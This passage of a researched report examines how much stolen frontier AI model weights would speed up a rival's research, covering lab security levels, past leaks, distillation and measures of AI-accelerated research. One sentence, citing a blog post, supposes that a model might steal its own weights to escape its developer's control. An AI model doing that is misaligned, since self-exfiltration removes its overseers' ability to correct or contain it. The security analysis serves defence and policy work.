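# Stolen AI model weights and how much they would speed up a rival's research

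## What model weights are and what else can be stolen

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, that store what the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model. Some companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude, keep their best models closed, meaning that they keep the weights secret. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. A rival company or foreign state that stole the weights of a leading closed model would have a working copy without having trained it. If the model were good at AI research, the thief might use it to speed up its own research and develop its next models sooner. The size of this effect is far from settled, and it depends on what the thief actually gets and what it could have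 used without stealing.

### How training produces the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Training sets these numbers; engineers don't choose them. The report uses "frontier model" for one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time.

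A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, turns each token into a row of numbers, and passes these through many layers of multiplication and addition in which the weights are the multipliers. Out comes a probability for every token that might follow. Before training the weights are random and the predictions are useless. Training then repeats one small step an enormous number of times. The computer runs the model on a piece of real text and scores how badly it predicted the tokens that actually came next; this score is the loss, L. It works out, for each weight w, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a little in whichever direction lowers the loss. In symbols:

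w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small number that sets the size of the move. After trillions of tokens the predictions are good, and the abilities that good prediction requires are somewhere in the weights. Developers go on to train the model on conversations and on tasks with checkable answers, which shifts the same numbers again.

All this takes computing work, or "compute", and a theft affects different kinds of compute differently. Training compute is the work spent on making a model. Inference compute is the work spent on running it once it is finished. Experiment compute is the work researchers spend on testing ideas, for instance by training many small models to see whether a new method helps. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, while running the model takes about two per weight for each token it reads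 or writes. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. Training then took about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and writing one token takes about 2 × 10¹². The developer could have had 60 trillion tokens of output for the computing cost of the training run. (Many current models use only some of their weights for any given token, which lowers both figures.)

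Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the entire cost of training it. *No one is safe* (ProtoThema, 2026) notes that training the most powerful models takes vast computing infrastructure, specialist staff and billions of dollars. The thief still has to pay for the compute used to generate each token, as a user of an open-weight model does. Anthropic has described harmless open-weight models as costing nothing besides the compute needed to run them. Stealing the weights also doesn't give the thief any more chips for running experiments.

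### Why the file is cheap to copy

Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay on security at AI companies, describes a trained model as "just a large file of numbers on a server". Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes or fewer, so a trillion weights take up at most about 2 terabytes, which fits on a home computer's hard drive. The cost of copying the file doesn't depend on how much it cost to train the model. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice at once that someone else has the model too.

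The essay then argues that an adversary needs only this file to match decades of work and trillions of dollars of investment. This seems too strong. To run the finished model, a thief needs the file and a program that describes how the layers fit together, though the program is tiny compared with the weights. Building the model's successor also requires knowing how the developer trained the model, and most of that knowledge is not in the file.

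Besides guards and passwords, the large size of model weights and the small number of places that hold them help protect them from theft. Companies store weights on data-centre servers and can monitor and restrict what leaves a data centre. But they cannot lock away the weights of a model in daily use. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027, assumed that about 1,000 employees at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic could interact with model weights in their daily research. A spy might recruit or coerce any of them.

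### Algorithmic secrets

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train and run better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of how to protect such knowledge (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "insights" for novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. To show their value, the study cites the trend in language models from 2012 to 2023, when the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer using methods two years old would need about eight times as much compute for the same result. The trend includes methods that researchers published openly, so stealing secrets could provide only part of this saving.

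Secrets take up far less data than weights. Dean's forecast defines good protection of secrets in terms of the 10 kilobytes of plain text that would be most useful to a rival, out of everything a company learned in the past month. The company is secure against a given class of attacker if, with 95% probability, no more than 1 kilobyte of this text (around 160 words of English) leaks. For weights, Dean considers about 2 terabytes leaving the company each month. He puts the ratio between the two amounts at around a million, but by his own figures it is two billion.

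Dean chose the kilobyte figure to make a forecast precise, and did not measure how much text a rival would need to reproduce a result. A full training system has far more code than that, and some of what makes it work exists only in the habits of the people who run it. Still, a good idea almost certainly takes up less space than the weights, and a person can remember it. Dean supposes that around 1,000 employees at a leading company have fairly broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory, which matters as much when rivals hire staff away as when they spy.

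Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach the same view from the defender's side. Weights are a digital object that a company can keep in one place and guard, while insights are spread across developers' hard drives, documents, messages, conversations and the memories of researchers and executives. The experts they consulted rated human weaknesses, including careless talk, as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level of capability. The RAND study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, arranging the work so that few people know the whole of anything important. At the strictest levels this involves isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Such rules interfere with research far more than guarding a file does, because researchers make progress largely by sharing information with one another. The study's lower levels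 of protection, however, are close to good industry practice, and many companies may have reached them already.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them, and they treat protecting the model as part of protecting the insights behind it. A company may still guard the two unequally. In their example, a company defends its weights against state agencies but its insights only against ordinary professional hackers, because it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

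### Outputs

A rival can also take what the model writes. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher", so that the student gains some of the teacher's abilities, often at much lower cost, as The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* explains. Outputs have no fixed size, because a rival can collect as many answers as it can get the model to give. A company cannot lock its model's outputs away, because they are the product it sells, but it can refuse service to customers it distrusts, forbid distillation in its terms of use and look for suspicious patterns in the questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information to help detect these patterns. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint November report on Chinese AI models that much of China's apparent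 progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

Model weights are easier to protect than secrets that fit on a page because they run to terabytes. Size doesn't protect a model's outputs in the same way, since any customer can buy as many as they like. But training a new model on those outputs produces only an imitation, whereas stealing the weights gives a rival the original model.

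### How well the companies guard their models

The usual scale for judging security comes from RAND's 2024 report on weights, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sort attackers into five classes: amateurs with up to $1,000 and a few days; individual professional hackers and small groups with up to $10,000 and several weeks; crime syndicates and malicious insiders with up to $1 million and several months; state agencies running a standard operation, with up to $10 million and a year; and the most capable states running a top-priority operation, with up to $1 billion and several years. Each class has a matching security level, so a company at level three can hold off the syndicates and insiders but not a state. The latest estimate, which the Financial Times published on 4 December 2026 and attributed to two people familiar with the matter, puts OpenAI and Anthropic at level three or just below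 it.

Reuters could not verify that report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, but it fits other assessments. Dean judged that in December 2024 companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were still at level two for their weights, with Google perhaps at three. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier companies broadly at level three. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the Financial Times report, cites Brianna Rosen, formerly of the US National Security Council, as saying that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fully meets even level three, which is itself well short of what is needed to defend against a state like China. If these judgements are right, the companies have improved by about one level in two years and remain vulnerable to the attackers who would have most use for a stolen model. An earlier essay, *AI companies are not on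 track to secure model weights*, guessed that reaching level five could take five years of research and heavy investment.

Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to strengthen the safeguards around its weights, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets.

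### The public record of theft

Few thefts of model weights by malicious actors have come to light, although OpenAI and Anthropic have described many cases of Chinese companies distilling their models, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story from around 1 October 2026. The story covers letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' weights, and for an account of their defences. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a click.

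The Financial Times report in December contains no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, as ynet notes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that neither a security incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred had delayed the company's next model.

The publicly known incidents involved things other than weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, where an intruder might find secrets but not a model's weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at outside firms had obtained a key that let them use models beyond their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could use for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took weights. The contractors could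 query the model only while their access lasted, but if they had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have cut them off.

It is hard to say how reassuring this thin record is, because companies have reasons not to publicise a theft, careful thieves have reasons not to reveal one, and a company at level three might well fail to notice a state at work. Security professionals whom Dean's team polled at workshops largely expected a state to steal a frontier American model before 2030, though people who work on the threat may be inclined to rate it highly. There is no public case in which outsiders could see how stealing a frontier model affected a rival's research, so every estimate of the speed-up has to rest on models of how research works and on evidence from related cases, such as what AI does for the companies that already have it.

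## What a rival could do with a stolen model

A rival with a copy of a leading model could run it as a research worker, train it further, use it to produce training data, study its design, or prompt it to reveal secrets it learned in training. Each use requires resources the rival must already have. Most give the rival a one-time gain without changing the pace of its research, but running copies as research workers could speed that research up.

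### A jump in ability and a rise in speed

Measure the thief's progress in months, where one month is what it would achieve in a month without the theft. If the theft gives a single jump worth J months, then after t months the thief has made J + t months of progress. If the theft instead multiplies its research speed by m, it has made m × t. Here m is the marginal gain: the thief's research speed with the stolen model divided by its speed with the best model it could use without stealing. The rise in speed has added (m − 1) × t months, and it overtakes the jump when

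t = J / (m − 1)

With a jump of six months and a marginal gain of 1.5, this takes a year. With a marginal gain of 1.1, it takes five years, by which time the stolen model would be long out of date. When the speedup ends, the thief keeps the progress it has made and goes back to its old pace.

The jump a thief gets from a stolen model is also limited to roughly how far it was behind the owner, so a thief nine months behind can gain about nine months. The gain from faster research has no such limit, although the owner has the same model and speeds up too.

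Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, drew the same distinction for models that companies publish. A new model that only replaces worse ones raises the level of the technology once. If it also leads people to do more research, the technology improves faster afterwards.

### Running copies as research workers

A model working as a researcher takes on a task such as making a training program more efficient. It writes the code, starts a small training run, reads the results and decides what to try next. The thief can run as many copies as its chips allow and have them work on the thief's unpublished code without showing that code to a competitor. A paying customer of the model's owner gets some of these benefits, but the owner can close the account and doesn't sell access to models it hasn't released.

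To use a stolen model for research, the thief must already have the chips to run it, the software that lets it operate a computer, and a research programme that can use copies of it. The thief also needs computing power to test the ideas the copies generate. The model has to be good enough at research to justify the chips it occupies, because the thief could use many of the same chips for experiments.

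This route speeds up the thief's research from the time the copies start useful work until the thief could have had an equally good model some other way. It therefore has the most potential of any route over a period of years, but it is also the hardest to estimate, because the whole estimate depends on m.

### Training from the stolen model

The thief can also train the stolen model further. Habibi notes that fine-tuning, which follows the long first stage of training on general text (pre-training), often takes only 10,000 to 100,000 examples and costs a fraction as much as pre-training. Leading developers have since begun spending far more on the later stages, but the thief also gets the results of that spending. To improve the model beyond that, the thief needs chips suited to training, its own data, and people who know how to train large models without damaging their existing abilities.

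Further training can greatly improve a model in a narrow field. Habibi cites MathCoder and WizardCoder, which outside developers made from Meta's LLaMA family. The developers reported that these models approached or slightly beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on standard tests of school mathematics and programming, where LLaMA itself had scored far lower.

Skipping pre-training gives the thief a one-time jump ahead. This might look like faster research for a while, because the thief can use the saved compute for experiments. Suppose a rival had planned a training run that would occupy 40% of its chips for three months, leaving 60% for experiments. If it cancels the run, it can use all its chips for experiments, about 1.7 times as many as planned. After three months the saving is used up, and the rival has to do a training run for its next model unless it steals again.

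A rival could also train its own model on the stolen model's output, which is called distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies warned that six Chinese companies were distilling American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Companies that distil a model through customer accounts get only as many answers as the owner allows, whereas a thief with the weights can generate as much text as its chips can produce. The thief can also record any reasoning the owner hides from customers and the probability the model gave to every possible next token, which carries more information than the chosen token alone.

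The thief still needs a student model to train on the stolen model's outputs. Although it already has the stolen model, it might want a smaller one that is cheaper to run, or one of its own design with the same abilities. Either way, the gain is a one-time jump, because a student that learns only by imitation tends to level off at or below the stolen model's ability. The thief could do better by training only on answers that pass an independent check, such as programs that run correctly, but then part of the gain comes from the checks and the compute to run them.

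### What the file reveals about how the model was made

A weight file stores the weights in blocks called tensors. One commenter answering the question *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* pointed out that a thief would at least get a list of the tensors and their sizes, and probably a useful name for each.

An engineer can work out much of a model's structure from the sizes of its tensors. If the first tensor measures 100,000 by 8,000, the model probably has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and turns each into a row of 8,000 numbers. The number of times a pattern of tensors repeats gives the number of layers. The sizes don't show every operation the program performs between the multiplications, or what data the developer used, in what order, or which designs it tried and abandoned.

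*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post that Dave Banerjee says he wrote hastily, concludes that stealing the weights reveals a model's architecture but not much else. A rival with capable engineers could copy a better architecture into its next model and save compute on every run after that. This is still a one-time jump, limited to the value of that design, because the weights don't help the rival find the next one.

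Banerjee allows an exception for a model that a company trains on its own internal documents, or that keeps learning from daily use inside the company (he calls this online learning). The company's algorithmic secrets could end up in the weights, and a thief could get them out by asking the model. A commenter objected that current frontier models can't describe all the techniques used to build them, and doubted that their training data includes such material. This seems right for models sold to the public, since a company that trained them on its secrets would be offering those secrets to every customer. The objection is weaker for an internal model trained to help the company's own researchers.

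The thief would still need researchers who can ask good questions, and compute to test the answers, because models also produce methods that sound plausible but don't work. The secrets would be no newer than the latest documents in the training data, so this too would be a jump, at best to what the owner knew at that date.

Banerjee himself raises a simpler objection to the claim that a thief learns little from the weights, which is that an attacker who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too. A thief with the training code wouldn't need to work out the architecture from tensor sizes, and could continue the training much as the owner would have. But code and weights don't always leak together. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, as the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese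 Firms* (2026) records, but the leak included no weights.

Taking the code as well makes the thief's one-time gain larger but does not raise its rate of progress, because a single theft yields only what the owner knew at that time. A spy who stayed in place and sent out new secrets every month would let the thief share in the owner's progress as it happened, but the thief could get that benefit without ever taking the weights.

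### Why an unreleased model is worth more

Most of the motives Banerjee lists are not about research. A thief might want to misuse the model after stripping out its safeguards, sell it to another state, or publish it on principle. If the thief is the model itself, it might want to escape its developer's control. The first two items on his list, as the same reader noticed, are reasons not to steal: the thief learns little about how to do AI research, and it couldn't make money by selling public access, because a company like OpenAI has more chips and lower costs and would undercut it. He also doubts that another state would pay much for stolen weights if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

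He thinks the theft that could matter for research is of a model that its owner uses internally but has not released. He imagines OpenAI running a "GPT-8" that makes its AI research five times as fast. A country that stole this model could use it for its own research and might overtake the leader. He adds that the model might be less worth stealing if it did not speed up research.

The argument that a stolen internal model would greatly speed up a rival's research depends on three premises. The model must speed up research a great deal, the thief must be able to use it about as well as its owner does, and the thief must not already have something similar. The first has to be measured, and the second depends on the thief's chips and skills. Unreleased and released models differ most on the third, because a rival can often use a released model through an ordinary account, so stealing it adds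 less.

Even in Banerjee's example, the thief would probably gain less than a fivefold speedup, because the progress multiplier of five compares research with AI help to research with none. If the thief's existing models already doubled its research speed, a stolen model that worked as well for the thief as for OpenAI would multiply that speed by 5 / 2 = 2.5. That gain would still be very large, and by the formula above it would overtake a six-month jump in four months. An internal model is also the kind most likely to contain company secrets, so the same theft might bring a jump as well.

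### NovelAI's image model, 2022

There is no publicly confirmed theft of a model as valuable as Banerjee's example, but the weights of three less valuable models have leaked. None of them could do AI research, so the leaks are evidence about building on a stolen model and learning from it, but not about running copies as researchers. The files also became available to everyone, whereas a spy would have given them to one well-funded rival.

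NovelAI sells subscriptions to a service that generates stories and images. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) reports that NovelAI launched an anime-style image generator on 3 October 2022, and that three days later hackers attacked its server and released the model and its training code. Anyone with a suitable computer could then generate for free the images that NovelAI sold for $10 to $25 a month. The basic design was already public, because NovelAI had made the model by further training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model.

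Zhang and colleagues used the leak to measure how a sudden supply of AI affected a market. On a leading Chinese platform where customers commission artists, they compared orders for anime character portraits, which the leaked model could draw, with orders for wallpapers, which it was unlikely to do well. Their results imply that the average price fell by about 47%, orders rose to over three times their old number, and revenue rose by about 76%. The paper reports a 64% fall in price and rises of 121% in orders and 56% in revenue, but those figures are changes in logarithms. If they were ordinary percentages, the changes in price and orders would have reduced revenue. The study compares only two categories, but the leak evidently had a quick and large effect on what people could make and sell.

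An effect on research is harder to find. According to a log on the Chinese hobbyist site novelai.dev, users of a popular free program could train "hypernetworks" by 11 October. These are small add-on networks that steer an image model towards a style, and NovelAI had developed its own version for its service. But NovelAI published an explanation of this and several other techniques that same month, so the leaked code can't have given outsiders much of a head start on them.

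Hobbyists also merged the leaked weights into other models so freely that they lost track. When someone asked one model's maker whether it was based on the leaked NAI model or a merge containing it, the maker said the leaked model might be in there, but that they had forgotten which models they had merged.

The leak gave the public one generation of NovelAI's product, and the company moved on to newer ones. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) explains that NovelAI made its third version from SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion. An anonymous enthusiasts' guide, *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, dates that version's release to November 2023, thirteen months after the leak. NovelAI has since given away the weights of the 2022 model, which it now calls its "oldest anime model".

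### Meta's LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It published the code and offered the weights to researchers who applied. Within a week someone leaked the weights to the public. The best-known account of what followed is an internal memo by a Google researcher, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, though they said they disagreed with it.

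The memo includes a timeline. On 12 March, nine days after the leak, a hobbyist had the smallest LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. It took ten seconds per token, according to *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (Willison, 2023). By the next day somebody had it running on a phone at 26 seconds per token, and a day later it ran on an older phone at one second per token. On 13 March, a Stanford team announced Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of following instructions, which others could reproduce for less than $600. Vicuna, which cost $300 to train, followed on 30 March.

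Willison reproduced a chart in which GPT-4 graded these models' answers on a scale where ChatGPT scored 100%. LLaMA's 13-billion-weight version got 68%, Alpaca 76% and Vicuna 92%. The memo's author called this way of grading suspect but thought the improvement was real. The Vicuna team had trained the model on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, so its ability came partly from OpenAI's model as well as from Meta's.

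Costs were so low largely because of a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of changing a large table of weights W, the developer leaves it alone and trains two thin tables, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. Training only B and A works only if somebody has already paid to train a good W, and the leak made one available to everybody.

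The memo's author argued that because such improvements can be stacked on one another, training a new model from scratch throws away earlier work, and those who keep building on existing weights will pull ahead. But NovelAI gave up its old weights later that year because a better base model had become available, which suggests otherwise.

Habibi's study comes closest to measuring whether research sped up. He compared the weekly activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with that of about 4,800 people who worked on major projects unrelated to AI. The researchers' activity dipped in the week of LLaMA's release, perhaps because they were trying it out, then climbed for several weeks and levelled off. He estimates that their activity rose by 40% to 140%, depending on the method and the period.

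Habibi is cautious about the cause. The researchers' activity was already growing somewhat faster than the other group's, he had no data on who used LLaMA, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. When he ended the comparison the day before GPT-4's release, the increase was smaller but still clear. He starts from Meta's release of LLaMA, a week before the leak, so he can't separate the work of people who had permission to use it from the work of people who didn't. Some of that work would have happened without the leak. Stanford's team, for instance, held back Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta, as *Runaway LLaMA* reports. Code activity also measures effort, which can double without doubling the pace of discovery.

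The 40–140% also shouldn't be read as what a rival company would gain. LLaMA did none of this research itself, but it gave people without a good model, many of them in universities, something to experiment on. In Habibi's count of contributions to public projects, academics' activity rose by about 43%, while the 27% rise among industry researchers was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. A large developer already has its own models to experiment on, so it would gain much less in this way. The open sharing mattered too. The memo's author thought Meta was the one clear winner, because it could use every improvement outsiders made to its model. If a state stole a model and kept it secret, neither the state nor the owner would get that free labour.

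### Mistral's "Miqu", 2024

In early 2024 a model of unknown origin called Miqu appeared on the message board 4chan. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, as VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms 'leak' of new open source AI model* reports. It was an old model, and the leaked copy was quantised, meaning that it stored each weight less precisely so that it would run on cheaper hardware.

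Although Miqu was old, it equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, in most early tests, and on one it beat every model except GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. People who wanted to build on Miqu first had to convert its quantised weights back into a form they could train. One of the resulting models, *Senku 70B Full GGUF*, scored 84.89 on EQ-Bench, a test of how well a model understands emotions in dialogue. Miqu had scored 84.5, according to XAGI Labs' *Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint*, so the extra training made almost no difference on that test.

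Mistral had made Miqu by retraining Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published openly, because it wanted to start working with a few customers quickly. Starting from Meta's weights got Mistral a product sooner, much as starting from stolen weights might, and the company still went on to develop new models of its own. A rival studying the leaked Miqu file would have learned little about how to develop new models, because Llama 2's design was already public and the file did not contain the data and training methods that Mistral had contributed.

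## How much AI speeds up AI research, and how that is measured

Any estimate of how much a stolen model would speed up a thief's research has to start with how much it speeds up its owner's, because the owner has the records. Published figures range from AI slowing programmers down by about a fifth to AI making researchers twelve times as productive. Part of this spread comes from better models, since the low figure dates from early 2025 and the high one from autumn 2026. Much of the rest comes from people using "speedup" to describe different measurements.

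### The progress multiplier

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its models to help develop better ones. A progress multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. The multiplier accounts for everything that takes time, including waiting for experiments to finish.

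It covers algorithms only. AI models improve partly because developers use more computing power and partly because they find better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same computing power. *AI 2027* puts algorithms at about half of current progress. Call the old pace of all progress 1, with half from each source. If AI multiplies the algorithmic half by m and computing power goes on growing as before, the total pace is

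S = 0.5m + 0.5

A progress multiplier of 1.5 makes models improve 1.25 times as fast, and a multiplier of 10 makes them improve 5.5 times as fast. The multiplier can also be calculated from the overall speedup with m = 2S − 1, where m is the multiplier and S is how many times as fast models improve. If a company's models improve twice as fast as before and AI help is the only reason, its progress multiplier is 3. These figures assume that algorithms supply half of progress, which is a rough estimate. If they supplied only a third, a multiplier of 10 would make models improve 4 times as fast.

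The multiplier is also a relative speed, and a high multiplier might not last. If human researchers would take ten years to run out of better algorithms to find, a company with a multiplier of 100 would run out in about five weeks.

### The labour multiplier

"10x AI R&D", a common phrase in debates about AI security, can mean that algorithms improve ten times as fast (the progress multiplier) or that AI does the work of ten times as many researchers (the labour multiplier, L). The labour multiplier is usually much larger than the progress multiplier, because ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips can't run ten times as many experiments.

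Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, converts one into the other with a rule he takes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Research speed is L^0.55 multiplied by experiment compute^0.45. With the same compute as before, this leaves m = L^0.55. The exponents are a judgement, and other models of the compute bottleneck give different ones. Combined with the even split between algorithms and compute, the rule gives these figures:

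| Labour multiplier | Progress multiplier | Total pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 66 | 10 | 5.5 |

If AI does the work of ten times as many researchers, the total pace of progress should come out at about 2.3. Putting 10 directly into the formula for total pace gives 5.5, which overstates the extra progress more than threefold. Most of the figures companies report about their own staff are closer to labour multipliers than to progress multipliers, and some are neither.

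### Timing programmers with and without AI

A randomized trial is the cleanest way to measure whether a tool speeds people up. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 open-source developers, randomly allowing AI on some of their tasks and forbidding it on others. The developers took about 20% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, even though they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR's follow-up later that year suggested a small speedup, of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low, because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to join a study in which they sometimes couldn't use it. By 2026, as Kwa notes, so many developers insisted on using AI that METR could no longer run such a trial. This suggests a large benefit, though the developers in the first trial would presumably have insisted too.

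Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on AI researchers. The Decoder reports that METR thinks comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be extremely informative but hard to organise.

Even accurate timings of single tasks would overstate the effect on research, because they leave out the work AI doesn't speed up. Suppose programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. Ten hours of work now take five and a half, so the researcher is 1.8 times as fast overall. If AI made programming instant, the researcher would still be only twice as fast, unless they changed how they worked. People do change how they work, so this calculation is also incomplete.

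### Asking people how much AI helps

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, academics, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and, separately, how much more useful work they had produced with it (value). The median answer for speed was 3 times as long. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much.

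The time AI saves on tasks differs from the value it adds because people take on more tasks when AI makes them quick. A researcher with AI may build an interactive dashboard for some data in ten minutes, where it would once have taken days. The time saving is enormous, but the project hardly benefits because the researcher would never have built the dashboard by hand. Value is closer to the labour multiplier, but people find it harder to judge than time saved.

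Survey respondents may not judge AI's effect on their work well. Seven people gave at least two value estimates of 10 or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the effect. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and keen AI users may have been more likely to reply.

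Anthropic's staff report larger gains. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, describes a March poll of 130 people in its research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by the autumn staff using the company's best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. These figures came from informal polls and interviews.

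Even if the answer of 12 were an accurate labour multiplier, it would mean a progress multiplier of about 3.9 and a total pace of about 2.5. Employees could therefore feel 12 times as productive while their company's models improve only about 2.5 times as fast.

### Counting code

Anthropic also measures how much code its engineers add to its software. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much per day as in 2024, and by May Claude had written more than 80% of the new code. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

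Kwa tried to work out what the rise implies. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, a researcher's output is the amount of code raised to the power of its share of the time, multiplied by the amount of other work raised to the power of its own share. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by

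8^0.5 = 2.83

This model assumes that code can replace other research work to a moderate degree, but Kwa's result hardly changes if code is a worse or better substitute. If code is of little use without more thinking to go with it, researchers spend less time coding, so the eightfold rise requires AI to make each hour of coding at least 23 times as productive. The hours freed for other work bring the total gain to about 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more time coding, so AI only needs to make each hour about four times as productive, and the total gain is about 3.

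The result depends more on whether a line of code is still worth as much as before. Kwa adjusts for AI helping less with important code than with trivial code, which lowers the gain to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's new code took 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, near the middle of that range, the real increase in code would be 4.4 times and the gain for researchers would be about 2. Kwa settles on about 2.5. He stresses that colleagues at METR disagree with him, and his estimate leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning or analysis.

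By Greenblatt's rule, 2.5 times the labour gives a progress multiplier of about 1.7 and a total pace of about 1.3. The eightfold rise in code, the fourfold rise in reported output and the one-third rise in the pace of progress could all be true of the same company in the same spring.

The time employees need to check AI's work may widen the gap between output and progress. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even outside the technical teams, employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Counting each agent hour as an hour of labour would give a labour multiplier of seven, but agent work that nobody has time to read may be worth very little.

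### What models can do on their own

Some of the most impressive results come from tests of models working without help. Before each release, Anthropic asks its model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long they take a skilled person. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on its newest tasks.

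In these tests a program can check the answer, and the designers have already decided what to aim for. The same was true of Anthropic's April experiment on AI supervision, in which people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Claude agents tried to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. They were scored on how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, compared with 23% for two human researchers in about a week. However, the method did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

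The agents did much worse on open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced shadow evaluations, in which they gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own model use, further credit for experiments and full web access. Someone who had worked on the original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

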